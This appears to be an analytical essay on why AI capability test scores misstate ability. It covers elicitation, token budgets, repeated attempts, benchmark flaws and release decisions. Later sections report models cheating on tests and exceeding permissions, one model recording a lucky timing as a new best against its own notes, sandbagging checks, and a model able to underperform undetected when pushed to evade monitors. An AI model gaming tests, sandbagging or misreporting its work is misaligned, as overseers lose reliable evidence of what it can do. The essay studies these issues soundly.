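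The third condition fails when the model learns inefficiently. If an expert needs a week for each demonstration and the model needs 300, the developer has to pay for nearly six years of work. In the password experiments, the tasks with long answers needed the fewest examples, which is encouraging, but those abilities were unusually easy to bring out. Redwood also raises a more speculative case, in which a model learns over a month of work by updating its own memory. Its developer may have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks, and so no way to bring out that ability.

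Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model could already do, by teaching it something new. Redwood's example is training a model to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2 could probably learn this, so success would be weak evidence of what the model could do before the training. The test score is too high if users can only send the model prompts. But if they can download the weights and fine-tune it themselves, what it can easily learn is part of the risk.

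### What papers and developers report

Readers could allow for weak elicitation if publications described it, but most academic papers don't. An audit by Gringras and Salahshoor covered 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% reported when the researchers ran the tests. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular model.

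The models were also usually behind the best available. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the median paper's model was 10.45 points below the leading model at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the size of the lag is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

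Modest shortcomings in a test could compound. Suppose nine features of the set-up, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each let the model show 95% of what it could do. If the losses multiply, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it shows only 39%. Real features interact, and a strong scaffold may make up for a weak prompt, so these figures are only an illustration.

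*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that developers elicited their own models' capabilities poorly, even though they know the models far better than most academics do and have more reason to test them thoroughly. On a subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 with the older model. Meta had concluded from its cyber tests that one of its models wasn't dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's results therefore hadn't shown that the model was safe, although Stein-Perlman grants that it wasn't dangerous.

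He concludes that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than true ones overall. That goes further than his evidence, since he says he cherry-picked the examples and that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. Anthropic had also warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. His complaint about disclosure is stronger, because if a developer doesn't describe its elicitation, outsiders can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the test.

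The examples concern models from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers may have improved since. Disclosure of test methods still seemed patchy afterwards. The CORE-Bench team wrote in December 2025 that most published evaluation results don't say which scaffold the testers used. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* notes that some organisations now report test limits, such as the number of tokens, but not consistently. Even a specialist evaluator may have to rely on a developer's claims. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

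Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview describes the simple request that its staff gave the model. The simplicity hardly matters for Mythos Preview, which succeeded, but it matters more for Claude Opus 4.6, which almost always failed in the Firefox experiment. The set-up was clearly good enough for a stronger model to do well, so most of the difference probably reflects a real gap in capability. But Opus 4.6 might still have done better with a different set-up, since changing the scaffold on CORE-Bench helped one Claude model and hurt another.

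### When to stop

Testers usually stop when they run out of time or when new methods no longer raise the score. Suppose a team tries six methods in turn and its best score goes from 20% to 34%, 41%, 43%, 43% and 43%. The team has good reason to think that trying more methods like these would waste money, but much less reason to think that 43% is the model's limit. A different kind of method may still raise the score, as step-by-step prompting did in 2022.

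The team can't use a statistical formula such as Good-Turing estimation to estimate what it has missed either, because the formula only works on random samples and the team tries the methods it happens to know. AISI's checklist for its staff includes running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. Following it should catch many careless mistakes, but nobody has a complete list of techniques. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

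A developer could also plant an ability in a copy of the model and ask its testers to find it. If they fail, they clearly need better methods, but success shows only that they can recover a level of performance somebody had already observed. As Redwood points out, the exercise can't include abilities that nobody has yet managed to bring out.

Redwood suggests a more modest claim that a developer can defend: its testers are better at elicitation than the people it is worried about. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to help with a weapon, those terrorists probably can't either. But the claim holds only for the methods known at the time, so the developer has to repeat the test as new ones appear. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the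 developer can restrict access when a later test gives a worse result. If the developer has published the weights, the contractors would have to stand in for everyone who might ever work on the model, and the developer couldn't withdraw it after a worse result.

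## How much does the result depend on the computing budget of the test?

Besides choosing a prompt and a scaffold, a tester has to decide how much computing to pay for. Tests of agents usually set a *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it. A model that runs out of tokens is marked as failing the task, even if it was close to the answer.

A tester can use a larger computing budget to allow the model one longer attempt, with time to explore, check its work and fix mistakes, or to let it start afresh several times. Ten million tokens would allow one attempt of ten million or ten attempts of one million. If the task takes at least three million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail. But if the model tends to settle early on one approach, and only one approach in five works, ten fresh starts may do better than one long attempt.

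A published score is therefore one point on a curve that relates success to computing. The score alone doesn't show whether the curve was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, a larger budget would have produced a higher score. If the curve had flattened, more computing of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Evaluators use the term *pass@k* for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates are the main statistic the institute reports from its pre-release tests.

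If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a developer that makes only ten attempts has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no success. Ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time if the success rate p were about 26%, which comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. So at 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. The developer would need 149 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 2%.

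These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks once each and solves two. It may have a 2% chance on every task, or it may always solve those two and never the other 98. With 100 attempts at each task, it would solve about 87 tasks in the first case and still only two in the second. Real models fall somewhere between. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the chance of at least one success in k attempts with the formula log(pass@k) ≈ akᵇ, which allows for a much slower rise. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time and b is −0.3 (an illustrative value), 100 attempts give a 37% chance of success instead of 87%.

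The user also has to work out which attempt succeeded. Someone with 100 candidate recipes for a toxin would have to make and test each one, which could cost far more than the computing.

### AISI's tests at larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the testing lab Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber tests typically allowed. Many earlier models had soon stopped improving with more tokens, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's larger follow-up study of 12 models on seven test suites.

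Six of the models took the five suites in the table below: three successive versions each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers within one attempt. In only five of the ten attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct. When the text of an attempt grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part.

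| Suite | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
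| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough averages. The paper gives each a margin of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

Whether the gains on software look small depends on the starting token budget. According to AISI's summary of the research, performance on the two software suites rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because some public tests of software skills already allow many millions of tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that point.

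On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and the models had no tools on HealthBench. But scores levelled off only when a single attempt was made longer. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would get that benefit only if someone could pick out the best answer.

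Dividing the budget also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added only 3 points on average, and the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### Time horizons at larger budgets

AISI also drew on earlier results from cybersecurity, where larger budgets had a clear effect. Around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of these took up to 50 million. All ten models tested on the narrow tasks were still improving at the 50-million cap. A separate test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

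A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs scales with the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot.

For this reason, estimates of time horizon are sensitive to the budget. On cyber tasks, the best models had an estimated 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

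Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the budget affects the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods, so they can't strictly be combined.

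Each further gain in score takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's March results, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if that rate held, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average, and always less than $60. A run with 48 times that limit could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

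The line may also flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period it examined. Models trained with more computing also scored higher at any given test budget. A model trained with a tenth of the computing would need about 25 times as much computing at run time to make up the difference. Users can therefore get more out of an old model by running it with more computing, but matching a new one may be very expensive.

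A comparison can be unfair even when every model has the same limit, because the limit may affect only some of them. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout design, the time limit stopped GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Readers often can't allow for such effects because the limits aren't reported. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their testing limits, 42 gave no token budget.

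### A budget of $300 per problem

In a more recent example, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five models 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so successes were easy to recognise. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

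The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that only the first result is a benchmark score, since the later attempts followed no fixed protocol. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the benchmark run accounted for roughly $20,000. The later attempts therefore cost about $67,000 for each of the three additional solutions.

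One of those three came from an accident in the benchmark run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts therefore ran well past the $300 limit. One of them, which actually cost $405, disproved the oldest problem in the set, posed by Erdős in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result from the score, as their rules required, so the attempt counts as a failure, though it would have counted as a success under a limit of $405 or more.

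The extra attempts also show that real results can be far from what the simple formula for independent attempts predicts. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It made 172 attempts, about three each, on 56 of the problems it never solved. Three failures on a single problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so a few more attempts might solve any one of the 56. But the 172 failures together suggest that the average success rate on these problems was below 2%, so most of them would probably have needed far more attempts, much larger budgets or a better model.

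The budget also had to cover writing the proof in Lean, so some failures may have had little to do with the mathematics. Epoch AI mentions that an earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Combining models, and correcting for luck

A user can also try several models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on the questions in 16 test suites, then estimated how well someone could do by choosing the best model for each question.

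Picking the model with the best record on each question would exaggerate the result. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten runs each, the luckiest will have about eight correct answers on average, which suggests a success rate of 80% rather than 50%.

The researchers corrected for this by measuring how the estimate changed as they included more runs, then extending that curve to an unlimited number of runs. They also built a statistical model of each question's difficulty and topic, and of each AI model's ability in that topic. On average, the uncorrected figures were 1.2% too high for accuracy and 37.5% off for cost. The correction is also uncertain, because in simulations the curve became predictable only after about 50 runs, and the researchers had ten.

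With the correction, choosing the best model for each question reduced errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model. This is an average of 16 percentage reductions, and it is strongly affected by tests where accuracy was already nearly perfect. On one programming test, for example, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction in errors. Average accuracy across the suites rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is a 36% reduction in errors. Both reductions are possible only if the user knows in advance which model is best for each question.

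According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. To get this figure, Fowler and colleagues assume that the user runs all 21 models ten times on every question, and that a free, perfect judge then finds a correct answer among the 210 if there is one. The average cost per question rises from $0.17 to $9.34. On TerminalBench, accuracy rises from 41% to 74%, and users could get some of that gain in practice where a program can check the work. Accuracy reaches 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but this result is much less informative because random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of hitting the right one within ten tries. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

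### When a finding of inability expires

If a developer finds that its model can't do a task for $300, that finding may stop being true without any change to the model, because the price of tokens can fall. Astra proved one of the Erdős problems for $617. If the price of tokens halved every year, the same attempt would cost less than $300 after a little over a year.

Cheaper tokens also make repeated attempts more affordable. Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $10 per attempt has a cost per success of $500, which would drop to $50 if prices fell by 90%. An attacker who couldn't afford $500 might be able to afford $50. A developer that had made only ten attempts would probably have seen no successes.

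The cost per success also depends on the budget for each attempt. According to AISI, this cost is high when the budget is very small, because few attempts succeed, and rises again when the budget is very large, because testers spend money continuing attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester can estimate what a cost-conscious attacker would have to pay per success by finding the lowest cost between these extremes.

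A finding that a model can't do a task should hold for longer if the model's score had already levelled off as the token budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues check this by measuring how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget. They count the remaining growth as weak if it is equivalent to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so findings about what they can't do there could be outdated fairly soon. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but only for the set-up tested, since a better scaffold might make the score rise again.

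AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question. Meanwhile, a developer can at least work out when prices have fallen far enough to justify repeating a test if it records the cost of each attempt, the number of attempts and how quickly the score was rising with budget at the end of the test.

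## When does a test score misstate what the model can do?

Weak elicitation and small budgets make a score too low. Faults in the test can make it too high or too low, and SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding skill, had faults of both kinds.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and edits the code, and it gets credit only if the edited code passes every hidden test. OpenAI had three software engineers check each problem in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they missed many faults. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found that 59.4% were flawed. One set of hidden tests required a function name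 that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair under another name would fail. In another case, the description covered one fault but the tests checked three.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but some of this apparent slowdown in progress may have occurred just because few solvable problems were left.

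GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, yet in its reasoning the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. It had apparently learned this in training, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or descriptions word for word, so they had seen some of the answers, though this doesn't show how much it raised their scores.

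The two faults don't cancel out, because memorization helps most on the flawed problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can produce what the hidden tests check for. A model that has memorized more of the projects can therefore look like a better programmer.

OpenAI switched to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks and software engineers found 249, so roughly 30% of the test was broken. Many of the broken tasks reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. Since these errors can lower or raise a score, nobody can correct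 the 80.3% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could evidently solve most of those problems without looking them up. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score fell by a similar amount.

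Anthropic found a smaller effect on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web. The change log of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card says Anthropic lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73% after marking three more answers wrong because the model had reached them by an unintended route. In a version with several cooperating agents, Anthropic removed the leaks and reran 11 affected problems, and the agents still answered 8 correctly. A leaked answer is a good reason to repeat a test, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

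### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

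| How METR counted attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if the attempts with cheating count as failures, 40% if the tester leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes.

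Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a user would have got the work they asked for. But as a measure of ability, it assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and Cursor's result suggests that this is often wrong. Counting cheating as success assumes that getting around a test takes the same ability as doing the work. Cheating may take considerable skill, but a company that needs working software can't use a trick that only satisfies the grader.

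Leaving the attempts out is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest. If models cheat more when honest work is going badly, this rule mostly removes attempts that would have failed, which makes the estimate too high. The exclusions also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon of this length, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

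METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours extrapolate far beyond the tasks. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

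METR instead based its judgement on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

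Testers have different rules for scoring runs in which a model cheats. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated in two new ways during tests of its AI research skills, and Anthropic left all the affected runs out of the final scores. METR would normally have counted those runs as failures, so the two organisations could publish different scores for the same behaviour.

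### From test results to useful work

People may conclude too much from a test result even when the test is sound and honestly scored. Anthropic's system card describes a formal version of the Firefox experiment, with 250 attempts in a simplified set-up that lacked some of the browser's defences. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the number of working exploits is good evidence of the model's reliability but weaker evidence of its range. Across runs with and without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.6.

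Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws, although their removal should have made the test harder. Anthropic suspects that the model had identified the flaws as promising and spent its effort on them, but could not exploit them. A developer that ran only the original test would have underestimated Sonnet 4.6.

People who use a model every day can also overestimate it. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, they claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it checked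 only positive claims and so could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

Mythos Preview had passed Anthropic's thresholds on nearly all of the company's automated research tasks. Those tasks have clear goals and a program to score the answers, whereas a researcher also has to decide what to try and whether to believe the result. In one session Anthropic describes, the model was trying to speed up some code. It ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had put the stable median at about 7.58 in its own notes. A test that kept only the best time would have recorded an improvement that didn't exist.

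Frontier models were already beating experts on some written biology tests when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they helped novices with laboratory work. The eight-week randomised trial, held in the summer of 2025, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Only 4 people (5.2%) with access to the models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) without it.

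Too few people finished for this result to show much about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

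Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In the group with models, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A pooled analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing how few people finished, estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

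Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models didn't help participants more, given their test scores. Experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. On one task the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. If so, the tests overstate how much a model helps a novice. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image. If so, the trial understates what a more skilled user could do. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more practice of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

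Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with models from 2026.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also score low because it deliberately holds back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts that scored above a set level and found one possible case, in which the model cheated and then chose not to submit its best-scoring answer. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging because the model's written reasoning suggests that it was trying to avoid looking like it had cheated.

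In four of the other transcripts, the model found an unfair shortcut, rejected it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer, which sometimes scored zero. Those low scores reflect good behaviour, but they would mislead anyone who read them only as a measure of ability.

If the check had caught every case, finding one in 1,000 would suggest a true rate below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic calls the check lightweight. It relied on another model to detect cases from the text, and a person reviewed only the ones that model flagged.

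Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance may be less informative for newer models. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model could underperform in tests without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, but it does make the absence of suspicious reasoning weaker evidence that the model was really trying than it was for earlier models. Fine-tuning the model on the task is a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes, and it worked well in most of the experiments with planted hidden abilities.

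### Recognising a test

*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a news site. Anthropic often measures *verbalised* awareness, or how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the rate as "significantly higher than in prior models".

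These rates are hard to compare. A model that reasons at greater length has more chances to mention a test, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Two methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another, gave the opposite result. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong. Petri's questioner often goes back and tries again when the other model shows awareness, so its rate also depends on how the researchers count the abandoned versions of a conversation.

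The 41.1% figure also doesn't measure how well Astra can tell a test from real use. If Astra also suspected a test in 40% of ordinary conversations, it could hardly tell the two apart. To avoid relying on what a model writes, Anthropic has looked for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to test awareness, but this only works if its researchers have identified the right patterns.

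Test awareness is a more direct problem for measuring behaviour than for measuring ability. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected it to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness. METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and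 says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour.

Test awareness can also make a model's behaviour look worse. In the transcript Anthropic classed as possible sandbagging, Mythos Preview read a comment in the task's code suggesting that the testers wanted to see whether models would take a certain shortcut. The model concluded that this was a capability test and cited the comment as a reason the shortcut might be allowed. It might have been more careful if it had concluded the work was real.

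There is much less evidence that test awareness lowers measured ability. A model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to do badly and act on it, even though the instructions usually ask for its best work. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts and found at most one such case. Recognising a test could just as easily raise a score, if it leads the model to look for the grading code. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and also cheated unusually often, but METR doesn't claim that one caused the other.

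## How do developers decide on release when they cannot rule an ability out?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though test scores may understate or overstate its abilities. Until 2025, most developers relied on the *inability argument*, that a model is safe to release because tests show it can't do the harmful thing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as developers' main argument at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer lists dangerous abilities, called red lines, and offers evidence that the model has none of them.

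*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. A red team, a group of people acting as attackers, lists the ways someone could cause a disaster with the model. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, which a model would need to be able to do to carry out any plan on the list. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks and tests it. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it couldn't cause the disaster even with every restriction removed.

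That conclusion holds only if fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, if the red team is about as good as the model's users at thinking up dangerous plans, and if the model doesn't become capable of the tasks after release. A developer can't be certain of any of these. Fine-tuning can fail when the demonstrations are poor, a red team of twenty may miss a plan that one of a million users thinks of, and a new scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. The weakest step in the argument is therefore inferring that the model lacks an ability because tests did not find it.

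### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance its new model could help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that its tests detect this ability 70% of the time when it is present and never give a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the tests would miss it in 90 of them. The 700 models without the ability would also pass, so 90 of the 790 models that passed, or about 11%, would have it. If the tests detected the ability 90% of the time, they would miss it in only 30 models, and the share would fall to about 4%.

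| Chance of the ability before testing | Chance after a clean result, 50% detection | 70% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 31% | 13% |

Nobody knows how often the usual tests find a dangerous ability when a model has one. To measure this, researchers would need to run the tests on many models whose dangerous abilities they already knew about from another source. Experiments with planted abilities come closest, but those abilities may be unusually easy to find. Before testing, developers also have to judge how likely the model is to have the ability. That likelihood should rise as models improve, so finding nothing on the same tests becomes less reassuring with each generation.

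Further tests help only if they can catch what the earlier ones missed. If a different kind of test would catch 70% of the missed cases, a second clean result lowers the 11% to about 4%. Running the same prompts again would leave it close to 11%. Developers also have to consider more than one dangerous ability. If there were ten independent abilities, each with a 4% chance of being present despite clean results, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the model had at least one of them.

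Whether 4% is low enough depends on how the harm compares with the cost of safeguards. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth having when the chance of the ability multiplied by the harm exceeds their cost. At 4%, the harm has to be more than about 25 times the cost. The harm from a pandemic would easily be that large, so a developer can reasonably add safeguards against an ability that it thinks the model probably lacks.

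In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, would fail within a year. Four months later, Anthropic released a model without making an inability argument for biological weapons.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

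Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards in its safety framework, although it hadn't determined whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's trial of whether Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon gave mixed evidence. According to the system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards off, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The measured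 ratio was below 2.8, but both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

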